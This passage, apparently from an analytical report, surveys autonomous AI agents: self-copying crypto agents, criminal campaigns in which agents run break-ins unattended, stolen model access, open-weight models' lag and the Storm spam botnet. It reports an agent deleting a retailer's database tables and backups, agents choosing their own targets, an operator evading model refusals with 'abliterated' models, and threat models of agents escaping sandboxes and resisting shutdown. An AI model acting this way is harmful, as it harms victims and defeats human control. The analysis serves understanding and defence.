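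Software updates are another means of control. EternalSeedBox's servers check a shared code repository every minute and install any new version, so anyone who controls the repository controls the whole fleet. Dogariu and Pouwelse found this useful for fixing bugs and mention a voting system that could replace it. Automatons also check GitHub for new versions, although Wen says each agent decides for itself whether to upgrade.

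Developers who want to make money have a reason to keep some control. Qu and colleagues expect early self-copying agents to share a wallet with their developer or to pay the developer a cut of their earnings. A shared wallet would let the developer stop the agents by withdrawing the money. The researchers expect fully independent wallets, which Automaton gives its copies, to appear later. Some people may still release independent agents simply as an experiment.

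Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected to Automaton. According to Nancy, he argued that widening the feedback loop between humans and AI produces garbage today and would increase the risk of irreversible harm once AI became powerful. He also thought it contradictory to call agents sovereign when most of them depend on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Nader Dabit, formerly of the crypto company Eigen Labs, thought the project might not last but welcomed it because he wanted the industry to try more strange ideas. People who share his view may fund agents that are unlikely to cover their own costs.

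The IC3 researchers are more worried about what they call Unstoppable Autonomous Agents, which nobody can shut down. Someone might release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape its sandbox and copy itself. Even an agent with a harmless goal could be dangerous, since acquiring money and avoiding shutdown are useful for almost any goal. The researchers suggest spending caps and automatic cut-offs for agents that hold cryptocurrency, but leave open how to stop an agent on a network where no single party has the authority to intervene.

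At the rate vmxd reports, an agent that earns nothing costs about $1,000 a year, which many hobbyists could afford. Self-funding matters more for agents that keep running after their sponsors lose interest or multiply beyond what their sponsors can afford. No documented agent has yet earned enough from honest work to do either. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady income may find that illegal work pays better, and an operator who runs it on stolen computing power has far lower costs.

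## Criminals who let agents run whole attacks

Automaton and its imitators could not find customers, but an agent that steals doesn't need any. In 2026, several security companies caught criminals using AI agents to carry out whole break-ins. A human usually set the objective and then let the agents work alone for long stretches.

These companies sell protection against such attacks, so they benefit from alarming findings. Much of their evidence also comes from criminals who left their own servers open to strangers, and more careful criminals may work differently.

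### What investigators found

The best-documented case is a campaign against hundreds of online retailers. Sela (2026) reconstructed it for the firm Gambit Security in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, after his team recovered the server where the operator kept tools, logs and stolen data. Three free, open-source programs carried out most of the campaign. One looked for weaknesses, another broke in, and a general-purpose agent called Hermes started and steered the jobs.

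Between 10 and 15 September, the operator launched 105 attacks and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. Over the whole campaign, which began in July, the agents stole details of at least 600,000 unexpired credit cards from two companies. Gambit found stolen data on the server and confirmed that some retailers' websites contained the operator's card-stealing code. For the rest, it relied partly on the agents' logs and reports, because the ones it could check were accurate.

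Sela calls the campaign "almost entirely unattended". The logs contain 1,951 prompts that a human typed to Hermes over 260 sessions, or 7.5 per session. Most were short instructions in Chinese to start an attack or try a specific next step. The agents therefore worked alone for hours at a time, but the operator kept coming back to decide how to use the access the agents had gained.

The agents also made destructive mistakes. @IT's *ECサイトを侵害してカード情報60万件超が流出 複数のAIエージェントが役割分担* reports that one agent, while cleaning up after itself at a bicycle retailer, deleted 180 database tables, including the administrators' own backups.

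Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November, describes a single operator in Taiwan who used twelve agents to target hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. The confirmed breaches were at universities and emergency services providers, where the attacker took medical and personal data.

Commercial models helped this operator build the system but refused to find or exploit weaknesses. Chinese open-source models also refused, and lectured the operator on the law. The operator then resorted to running "abliterated" models, which have been altered to stop refusing, on local hardware. These were less effective, made frequent mistakes and at times produced more material than one person could handle.

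The operator had told the agents not to interrupt with questions, so the agents decided on their own which targets were in scope. They ruled out some potentially valuable ones, including a Honduran military base.

Google's case involves the least human input, but its scale is unknown. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) summarises a November report from Google Threat Intelligence Group on a system called exploit_agent. The system uses several language models to work out which flaw a new security patch fixes. It then writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and launches it without waiting for a human. Google found the system on an exposed server, along with data stolen from victims that seemed to include French media and education websites.

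However, NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google didn't disclose the number of victims or show that the stolen data came from exploit_agent's attacks, so a human with a stolen password could have taken it. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, was firmer, telling Information Age that the operator had automated everything up to gaining unauthorised access to organisations. A comment in the system's settings called it a "pilot", so the operator may still have been testing it.

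Symantec's October finding sounds the most dramatic but has the least evidence of success. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. An attacker's agent tried to use the decoy as its language model and sent it its full instructions, with definitions of about 74 tools. The instructions let the agent take up to 100,000 steps without human approval, in what its makers called "Skynet" mode. At an assumed ten seconds a step, that would be more than eleven days of work.

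The honeypot didn't run any of the tools, so 100,000 is a limit the operators set, and nobody has seen the agent reach it. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that the criminals stole login credentials. Arab 48's *قراصنة يستهدفون نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي لتحويلها إلى أدوات للهجمات الإلكترونية* (2026) relays Symantec's caution that capturing the instructions doesn't prove the agent carried them out. The caution is more convincing than TechRadar's claim because Symantec's evidence came from the honeypot.

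Better evidence of long unattended runs comes from research by the security firm Check Point on ARTEX, a free attack-testing tool that criminals have adopted. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in one campaign ARTEX's agents produced over 400,000 messages across 292 targets, about 1,400 per target, with no human instructions after the initial setup. Agents can send many messages without making progress, so these counts don't show whether the attacks succeeded. The FBI nevertheless thought ARTEX serious enough to issue an alert on 13 November, which said attackers had used it since at least August against targets including banks, government bodies and hospitals.

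### What an attack has to earn

Suppose an attacker tries *n* targets at a cost of *c* each and succeeds with a share *p* of them. If a success is worth *V* on average, the profit is

*n*(*pV* − *c*)

so the attacks pay when *V* is greater than *c*/*p*. At $25 a target and one success in a hundred, a success has to bring in over $2,500.

The $25 figure comes from the retail operator's own accounts, in which 101 completed scans cost between $3.13 and $79.31 each, with a mean of $25.46. According to @IT, this covers only the scan, not infrastructure or whatever the agents did after getting in.

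Total spending gives a more useful upper limit on the cost per company. The operator spent $7,005.71 on models in the four weeks to 25 August, about $250 a day, then continued for three more weeks at roughly twice the daily volume. Sela puts the total at $12,000 to $18,000. If the campaign had compromised only the 27 companies from mid-September, models would have cost at most $667 per company. The true figure is probably much lower, because the campaign had affected at least tens of other companies since July.

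One success in a hundred also looks like too low an estimate. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a campaign that began on 25 September and tried over 1,200 websites in a few weeks. It breached about 100 companies for about $5,000 in model costs.

| Case | Model cost per target | Success rate | A success must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | $25 | 1 in 100 | $2,500 |
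| Same, with 90% of the cost moved to a victim | $2.50 | 1 in 100 | $250 |
| Campaign that Forlini describes | About $4 | About 1 in 12 | About $50 |

Neither campaign's income is public. But the retail operator could have covered even the highest estimate of the model bill by selling all 600,000 card details at three cents each. The cards may well have been worth more, although stolen details lose their value once banks cancel them.

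The operator's time is also a cost. If writing each of the 1,951 prompts and reading the reply took five minutes, the total would be about 163 hours, or $3,250 at an assumed $20 an hour. By comparison, one of the three programs ran scans for 633 hours in late August.

Vanderlee expects the wider reach of automated campaigns to make up for any fall in their success rate. According to the formula, wider reach can do this only while *pV* is greater than *c*. If *pV* is less than *c*, adding targets makes the attacker lose money faster, unless somebody else is paying for the model.

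### Stolen access to models

The agent Symantec described avoids the cost by running on other people's models. Security researchers call this LLMjacking (LLM stands for "large language model"). An attacker finds a model that its owner has left open on the internet, or steals the key to a company's paid account, and the owner gets the bill. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* notes that the attacker also stays anonymous and avoids account bans.

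Sysdig, another security company, saw an attacker do the same on 12 June 2026, using somebody else's exposed model to drive an automated hacking tool.

Criminals have many AI servers they could hijack. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) cites a survey by SentinelLabs and Censys that found 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for using AI models on one's own machines. About half could take automated actions as well as produce text. Many of them probably run small models that would be bad at carrying out attacks.

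Commercial accounts give access to stronger models. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, handled several thefts in 2026 that ran up charges of over $100,000 in a single day, and the worst reached $1 million. A day's theft on that scale would pay for about 3,900 scans at the retail operator's average price. In October, attackers broke into accounts at OpenCode, an AI programming platform, and spent its users' money. Forlini reports that some users lost as much as $1,700.

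Criminals can also buy stolen access instead of stealing it themselves. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that underground shops advertise it for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for. Buyers can use it for anything, including ordinary programming, so we can't tell from the size of the losses how much stolen capacity goes to attack agents.

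Stolen access also tends to be short-lived. One botnet made millions of requests in about 24 hours before somebody revoked the credentials. An agent that depends on stolen keys has to keep finding new ones, and the agent Symantec described has tools for that. Symantec thought each compromise was "capable of funding the next".

If that worked, the agent's victims would pay for its model, and it could keep running even after its operator was no longer willing to spend money. It would meet Qu and colleagues' break-even condition mainly by avoiding its largest cost, which is much easier than finding customers.

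### Fraud

The investigations above concern break-ins and give far less information about scams, which target people. TechRadar reports that Google found a contractor building a platform to manage over 100,000 accounts, with automated agents running thousands of fake personas. Such a platform could be used for romance scams, but it could just as easily be used for propaganda or fake product reviews. The account total also doesn't show how many people the personas talked to or whether anybody lost money.

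The computer scientist Craig Costello told Information Age that AI already lets less technical customers of phishing services (businesses that rent out tools for sending fraudulent messages) tailor their campaigns. These customers still plan the fraud, and the AI helps with the messages.

The retail campaign supplies fraudsters with card details. Selling the details or buying goods with them is a separate job that requires buyers or delivery addresses, and people probably still do most of it.

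None of this measures the share of scams that an agent runs alone from the first message to the payment. Scammers have a strong incentive to automate more. In an invented example, a scammer pays someone $5 an hour to spend ten hours chatting to each target, and one target in a hundred falls for it. Each victim then has to lose over $5,000 for the scam to make a profit. If an agent does the chatting for $1 a target, the threshold falls to $100, so scammers can profit from people who had too little money to be worth targeting before. But the evidence so far mostly shows people using AI to run accounts and write messages for schemes that people designed.

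### More attacks or better detection

Most available counts could rise either because agent attacks are increasing or because people are looking harder for them. Symantec's honeypot, a decoy system, received over 127,000 requests, but most were scans and attempts to use stolen keys, and a honeypot can't record requests from before it was switched on. GreyNoise, which monitors malicious internet traffic, recorded 91,403 attack sessions against AI systems between October 2025 and January 2026. According to Infobae, they belonged to two campaigns, so a large total can come from very few people.

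Google counted 22 zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that have no fix yet) in August 2026, up from an average of at least eight a month in 2025. This count is a poor measure of attacks run by agents, because it includes attacks by humans and because exploit_agent specialises in flaws that already have a fix. The number of published exploits is an even worse measure. After two patches for the programming language PHP came out on 21 October, hundreds of exploits that didn't work appeared online, and defenders had to check each one.

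The investigators' language also doesn't show whether attacks are fully automated. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale" in May, six months before the group announced the first fully automated exploitation it had identified. Many such attacks may have happened before the first one that investigators identify. Google also notes that the current attack programs give up stealth for speed and leave traces, which should make them easier to catch than a patient human.

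The retail campaign provides cleaner evidence. Its daily volume of model calls roughly doubled after 25 August, and better detection can't explain the rise because both figures come from the same operator's records. But this is only one operator, and the later campaign that Forlini describes might be the same person's work, since it started three days after Gambit published its report and also used models from DeepSeek and Anthropic.

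Given these cases, real growth in agent-run attacks during 2026 is very likely. Better models, free attack tools and a price of about $50 a breach should attract more criminals, and several companies working from different evidence found such attacks within about two months. The rate of growth is unknown.

### Unattended work and open-ended goals

All these operators let their agents act without approval, at least within a run. The agents differ more in scope and in whether their job ever ends.

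| Operation | Approval step | Scope | When the job ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail campaign | None within a run; human prompts between stages | Retailers the operator selected | When the agent gets in, runs out of time or the operator stops it |
| Twelve agents in Taiwan | None; the operator told them not to ask | Wide, though the agents applied limits of their own | Unclear |
| exploit_agent | None between patch and attack | Popular web applications | Never, while new patches appear |
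| Symantec's captured agent | None for up to 100,000 steps | Any vulnerable system it can find | Never; it reinfects old targets and looks for new ones |

The last two have literally open-ended goals, since no number of infected machines would be enough. But an open-ended goal can still be narrow. The operators of Symantec's agent chose the crime, supplied the tools and specified what to install on the victims' machines, which was cryptocurrency-mining software. Somebody who tells an agent to "make money" leaves all of these decisions to the agent.

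Criminals have good reasons to make those choices themselves. An agent that picked its own objectives might attack a target that brings in the police, or spend weeks on a scheme that earns nothing. The Taiwanese operator's agents showed similarly poor judgement, from the operator's point of view, when they passed over valuable targets. Acronis describes their autonomy as excessive. Grace's remark that employers prefer predictable staff seems to apply to criminal employers too. The operators wanted obedient agents that could work through the night, and nothing in these cases suggests demand for agents with purposes of their own.

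That preference may be hard to maintain as campaigns grow. Running agents is cheap, so the main limit becomes the operator's attention. An operator who could decide what to do about each of ten break-ins would, with a thousand, have to ignore most of them or let the agents decide. The retail operator had already let agents choose how to attack each company, and could next let them choose which companies to attack and what to steal. Hendrycks predicts a similar path for legitimate companies. The forecast for criminals is plausible, but so far there is little direct evidence for it.

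The harm doesn't depend on that forecast. In the earlier calculation, a niche with 1% of all agents did more harm than the mainstream once about one in a hundred of its agents caused a serious incident each year. Criminals easily exceed that rate with agents that do more or less what their operators tell them. Within six days, the retail operator compromised about one company for every four attacks launched.

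Criminals' use of autonomous agents may also lead cautious buyers to drop approval steps they would otherwise have kept. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said that defenders "will have to embrace agentic defence" or risk falling behind. Google sells such defences, so he isn't neutral. But if an attacking agent can reach its goal in minutes, as Vanderlee says, a company that waits for a human to approve each countermeasure may act too late.

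## Open-weight models: use that no provider can refuse

When commercial models refused to break into other people's computers, the Taiwanese operator of the twelve attack agents switched to altered models run on local hardware. The operator could do this because some developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that determine what a model writes.

A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs on servers that its developer or a partner company controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can monitor those requests, block some of them and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control over a copy running on a private machine. The licence may prohibit fraud, but nobody monitors how the copy is used to enforce it.

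Publishing weights is also irreversible. A developer who finds people misusing a closed model can withdraw it or improve its safeguards for everyone at once. Once the weights are published, the developer can delete only its own copy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that other people can keep copying and sharing theirs.

Developers train open-weight models to decline harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the models further, and AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of recent open-weight models.

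### How far behind they are

The best closed models are still better than the best open-weight ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Scores for individual models are much less certain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, but its confidence range of 148 to 159 is wider than the average gap.

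In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for models from most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks. On these, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

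AISI tested only hacking and warns against inferring anything about other capabilities. It also considers the tests on simulated networks weaker evidence because it used few networks. Still, those tests are closer to the work of an unscoped agent, which has to keep a long job going without help.

Newer estimates fall in a similar range. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index and found Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, 177 days behind.

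| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability | About 3 months |

Part of the variation comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day. If each new open-weight leader arrives *L* days behind and keeps the lead for *T* days, the average lag is *L* + *T*/2. With a 64-day lag at release and an assumed 60 days between leaders, the average lag is 94 days.

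The true gap may be larger than most of these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month gap would really be nearly eight. It also notes that tests may overstate the gap, because people often run open-weight models through outside hosts, some of which may run them badly.

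### What a few months' delay means

A closed provider may decide that a new capability is too dangerous for most customers. If open-weight models lag closed ones by six months, anyone who can run the best open-weight model will have something similar after about that long, whatever the provider's policy. AISI describes the interval as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before everybody else gets the same tools.

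Access to Anthropic's restricted model Mythos is still worth debating despite this progress, because six months is long enough to repair a lot of software. Uren (2026) disagrees in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The lag may also be longer for the capabilities that providers restrict. AISI found unusually large jumps in hacking ability in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and says its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. When AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

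Restricting a model may slow down imitators. Many people believe that Chinese developers rely on distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, though several of those companies deny it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that better defences against distillation, together with tighter American controls on chips, could widen the lag to nine months. Even if this conjecture is right, the niche would still be less than a year behind.

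How much the lag matters depends on the agent's task. An agent competing for freelance work needs to be about as good as its rivals, so being six months behind could cost it most of its income. An agent that posts messages or sorts files only needs to reach a fixed standard, and a lag just means it gets there later. In 2023, Benaich suggested that free models as capable as GPT-4 might end Auto-GPT users' dependence on OpenAI. Kimi K2.6 scores about 26 points higher on Epoch AI's index than GPT-4, which scored 126.

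### The memory a large model needs

Permission to run a model is little use without a computer that can hold it. Developers often store each parameter in two bytes. Users can compress it to half a byte, which leaves only 16 possible values and usually makes the model slightly worse. For a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the calculation is

1.05 × 10¹² parameters × 0.5 bytes = 525 × 10⁹ bytes

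or about 525 GB. The computer also needs working space for the text that the model is processing, and agents process a lot of it. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, found that the average agent request on one large service used 48,282 tokens. At an assumed 100 kilobytes per token, each request in progress would take up another 4.8 GB.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at half a byte each |
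|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB |
| Llama 70B, the basis of Truth Terminal | 70 billion | 35 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI | About 120 billion | 60 GB |
| The example above | 1.05 trillion | 525 GB |
| Amazon Ergo | About 1.1 trillion | 550 GB |

A good home graphics card has perhaps 24 GB of memory, so the 525 GB model would need 22 such cards. Two of Nvidia's Rubin chips, with 288 GB each, could hold it and leave 51 GB free, but Nvidia builds those for data centres.

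An owner could get around the limit, though slowly, by keeping the model on disk and loading only the parameters needed for each token. Ergo's label indicates that it uses only about 55 billion of its parameters per token, which is about 27.5 GB. At an assumed 5 GB per second, each token would take 5.5 seconds, and a reply of 1,000 tokens would take about an hour and a half.

Renting is also much cheaper for most people. Using advertised prices, AISI estimated that a test run of 100 million tokens cost about $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 on Claude Opus 4.6. If a machine big enough for GLM-5.2 costs $50,000, the same money would buy about 109 billion rented tokens, enough for an agent to send an average-sized request every minute for over four years. The machine's owner would also pay for electricity. Owning makes sense mainly for people who need privacy, expect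 to lose rented access, or can keep the machine busy with many agents.

A small model such as Qwen 3.8-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, fits on one home graphics card, so its owner can run it without an outside company seeing or refusing the requests. Running it costs about $43 a month in electricity if the computer draws 400 watts day and night and the rate is 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner gives up a lot of capability, though. Tom's Hardware reports that Qwen 3.8-27B scores 20 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for the closed Claude Fable 5.2.

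Models that people can run at home keep improving too. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards trailed the best models by a year or less, though that gap may have changed since. However, an agent running on a home model still needs an internet connection, and usually accounts with other companies, to do much outside its own computer.

### What hosts can see and refuse

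Because of these costs, most people who use the largest open-weight models probably rent them from a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers. Renting restores some of the control that publishing the weights removed. The host's computers must process the customer's text, so the host can inspect it unless it has promised not to. It can also refuse a request, close an account or decline to offer a model.

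OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, shows what such companies may know. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that it records each request's time, model, number of tokens and any tool use, along with the customer's billing location. It sorts about 0.25% of requests by topic, all from customers who agreed to this in return for a discount. These records could show that an agent ran all night, but not whether it was writing software or carrying out a scam.

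A host's refusal is weaker than a closed developer's because other hosts can offer the same model, and a customer needs only one to accept. If ten hosts each had a 90% chance of turning a customer away, and they decided independently, the chance that all ten would refuse would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Real hosts follow similar laws and may use the same payment companies, so their decisions aren't independent, and the chance that all ten would refuse is higher than this calculation suggests.

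### Who uses open-weight models

Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, found that open-weight models processed about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Usage stayed high after the first weeks of a release, which suggests that people were using the models for real work and not just trying them out of curiosity. Programming and roleplay were especially popular uses across open and closed models combined.

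The share has since grown. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) put it at 69.1% of tokens from named models in the latest week it covers. Agent use grew even faster. Borri and colleagues count a response as agentic if it ends with the model calling a tool, such as a program that runs code. By that definition, agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later.

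Neither source gives open-weight models' share of agent use, but their figures together imply a minimum. Closed models had at most 30.9% of tokens in the week Tunguz analyzed. Even if agents used all of those, the remaining agentic tokens must have come from open-weight models. Tunguz published his analysis in early June and revised it at the end of August, so the minimum can be calculated with the agentic share for either May or August. With May's 56.3%, open-weight models accounted for at least 45% of agentic tokens (25.4 of the 56.3 points). With August's 70.8%, they accounted for at least 56%. These estimates are rough because the sources don't count exactly the same tokens, but open-weight models probably ran about half or more of the agent work on OpenRouter by mid-2026.

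OpenRouter is not typical of the market. It handles about 2% of the world's tokens, and it attracts developers who want to switch between models. Someone who only wants Claude can go straight to Anthropic. Tunguz accepts that open-weight models are still a fraction of overall use. However, no routing service can count requests that never leave a private machine.

Most of this use doesn't look like the niche. OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, told Dataconomy that Chinese open-weight models are "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms". Borri and colleagues found that programming made up a third of sampled tokens in mid-2026 and agent tasks such as multi-step planning made up another third. A tool call doesn't show what approval steps an agent has, how broad its scope is or whether its goal has an end, so a company's agent that looks up delivery dates is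 counted the same way as an Automaton trying to keep itself running.

### The dispute over release

AISI notes that publishing weights lets ordinary users keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to an unusual task, and build on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own work, also requires access to weights.

Supporters also argue that defenders need open models. During an internal OpenAI test in July 2026, two of the company's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* argues that American companies allow only a few hundred approved organisations to use their best hacking models, and that nobody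 drawing up such a list can predict who will be attacked next. For most countries and companies, open models may be the only realistic choice.

Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, but a hospital can't replace its systems that quickly. He thinks developers should keep dangerous capabilities closed. They could still publish most models, but somebody would have to test each one first and be willing to withhold any that proved dangerous.

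Another argument for open weights is that if a handful of companies control every capable model, they can decide which governments, competitors and critics get to use AI. Open weights weaken that control because users can keep running a model even after a dispute with its developer. But a few large companies still decide what to train and whether to publish the next version.

The defence argument is strongest for organisations that can't access a restricted closed model, and weakest where a model helps attackers exploit flaws that defenders are slow to fix. In October, for example, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

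But one developer's restraint would achieve little, because risk-tolerant users need only one good model, from any developer. If no Chinese company had published weights, the best open-weight model on Raschka's index in December would still have been at least as good as Ergo. The lag would have grown from 93 days to at most 177.

### Who pays for the training

The companies that publish leading models aim them at mainstream customers. Moonshot and the French company Mistral promote their latest releases for work in finance, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* describes American models that companies can run on their own servers. The accounting firm EY is already adapting Nvidia's models to financial documents, and the startup Reflection launched with more than 40 partners,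 including Microsoft.

The cost of training gives some idea of how much the niche saves by using open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5. If a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour, the training took about four million chip-hours, or $8 million. The crypto project ai16z, whose treasury peaked at $23.0 million, could have paid for that computing, but the figure excludes the researchers, the data and earlier failed experiments. Epoch AI's much less certain estimate for the closed model Grok 4 is 86 times as many calculations, which would cost about $700 million at the same price.

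Niche users get their best models free from companies that hope to earn money in other ways, and those companies could stop releasing them. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba has kept the weights of its larger Qwen 4 model private, and that Google has published no new generation of its open Gemma models since April. If every developer stopped releasing new weights, niche users could still run agents on the models they had already downloaded and retrain them cheaply for particular jobs, but they would fall from months to years behind the best closed models.

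## Spam: an earlier automated trade kept alive by very few customers

Free open-weight models spare niche users the cost of training, but somebody still has to pay to run the agents. Email spam is an older form of automation that a few customers paid for and nearly everybody else rejected. By 2008, spammers were sending an estimated 120 billion messages a day, and hardly anyone admitted to buying what they advertised. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how many people bought it.

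### Inside the Storm botnet

The researchers studied Storm, a botnet with three layers. A few master servers issued commands. Some of the hijacked computers acted as proxies, which relayed the commands, and the rest were workers, which sent the spam. Each worker requested a job and received a message template, a list of addresses and some words for varying the text. It then sent the messages and reported which had gone through.

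Storm infected computers indiscriminately, so the researchers could join its network by letting it infect theirs. They ran eight proxies and altered the instructions passing through them so that links in the spam led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. Visitors to the copied pharmacy could fill a shopping cart, but got an error page when they clicked "Checkout". The researchers sent no spam themselves, and the same people would have received Storm's messages anyway.

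They followed the pharmacy campaign for 26 days in March and April 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages assigned to workers | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy, without automated ones | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to check out | 28 | 0.0000081% |

The 28 attempted purchases amount to one for every 12.4 million messages. The researchers counted them as sales, though they couldn't tell whether each customer would have paid. All but one were for "male-enhancement" products.

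### From messages to income

The 28 carts had an average value of $97.57, so the income was

28 × $97.57 ≈ $2,732

or about $7.86 per million messages. The eight proxies handled only about 1.5% of Storm's workers. Dividing by 0.015 gives roughly $182,000 for the whole botnet over the 26 days, or $7,000 a day. The campaign was active on only 19 of those days, and at its active rate it would have brought in about $3.5 million a year.

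Because the sample contains only 28 purchases, the income estimate is uncertain. If purchases are independent, 28 is consistent with a long-run average of about 19 to 40, which puts yearly income between $2.3 million and $5 million. The 1.5% is also an estimate, and the researchers strongly caution against applying their conversion rate to other spam.

Whether the campaign made a profit depends on what it cost to send. Spammers who hired someone else's botnet reportedly paid a little under $80 per million messages, so this campaign would have cost them almost $28,000. They would probably also have had to give about half of the $2,732 to the pharmacy's operator. Hiring a botnet would have been profitable only at a twentieth of the price.

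Kanich and colleagues infer that Storm's operators were sending the pharmacy spam themselves, from computers they had already hijacked. The victims paid for the electricity and the internet connections. The agent that Symantec caught cut its costs in much the same way, by using other people's models.

Storm also used spam to recruit more computers. One campaign offered recipients an electronic postcard that was really a copy of the Storm program. The researchers substituted a harmless program, and about one message in 265,000 led somebody to run it. They estimated that such campaigns could add between 3,500 and 8,500 computers a day.

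Only a minute fraction of the people Storm emailed bought from the pharmacy, but a full year at the campaign's active rate would have produced about 36,000 purchases. Storm could find that many buyers because emailing another million people cost almost nothing. For the same reason, other people's hostility did little to stop it. If better filters halved the response rate, a spammer could send twice as many messages, and Kanich and colleagues say that filtering did push spammers to send more.

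### The shutdown of McColo

Spammers still depended on services that could refuse them. One was McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers included the operators of several botnets. On 11 November 2008, its two internet providers cut it off after the Washington Post showed them evidence of what those customers were doing. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that six major botnets lost contact with their controllers, which left the hijacked computers infected but without instructions.

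Estimates of the immediate fall vary because each security company saw different mail. ITBusiness.ca reports that IronPort's count fell by 41%, from 190 billion messages a day in October to a projected 112 billion on the day of the shutdown. Symantec put the fall at about 50%, according to eWEEK (2008), and Clayton cites reports that only a third of the spam was left. In his own data, from a British internet provider, the drop was also large but varied by type of spam. On its busiest days before the shutdown, the provider had rejected 900,000 messages to addresses that didn't exist, compared with about 50,000 a day afterwards.

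Four days later, McColo found a reseller willing to reconnect it. Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, reports that the connection lasted only a few hours, during which McColo's botnets started sending spam again.

The wider recovery took longer. Spam began to rise after two weeks, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009), and Symantec reported it at 80% of its earlier level by 23 December. The German company eleven reported a full recovery in the first week of February, in a press release that Dark Reading's *Eleven* (2009) reproduces. Google (2009) did not see a full recovery until the second half of March. If spam halved and then recovered steadily over four months, the shutdown prevented about one month's worth of spam.

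Later shutdowns achieved less. MxToolbox's *Spam and Virus Trends from Google Postini* (2010) says that spam recovered in under a month when the host 3FN went offline, and in two days when Real Host did. Botnet operators had presumably learned to keep spare controllers elsewhere.

### Thirteen banks

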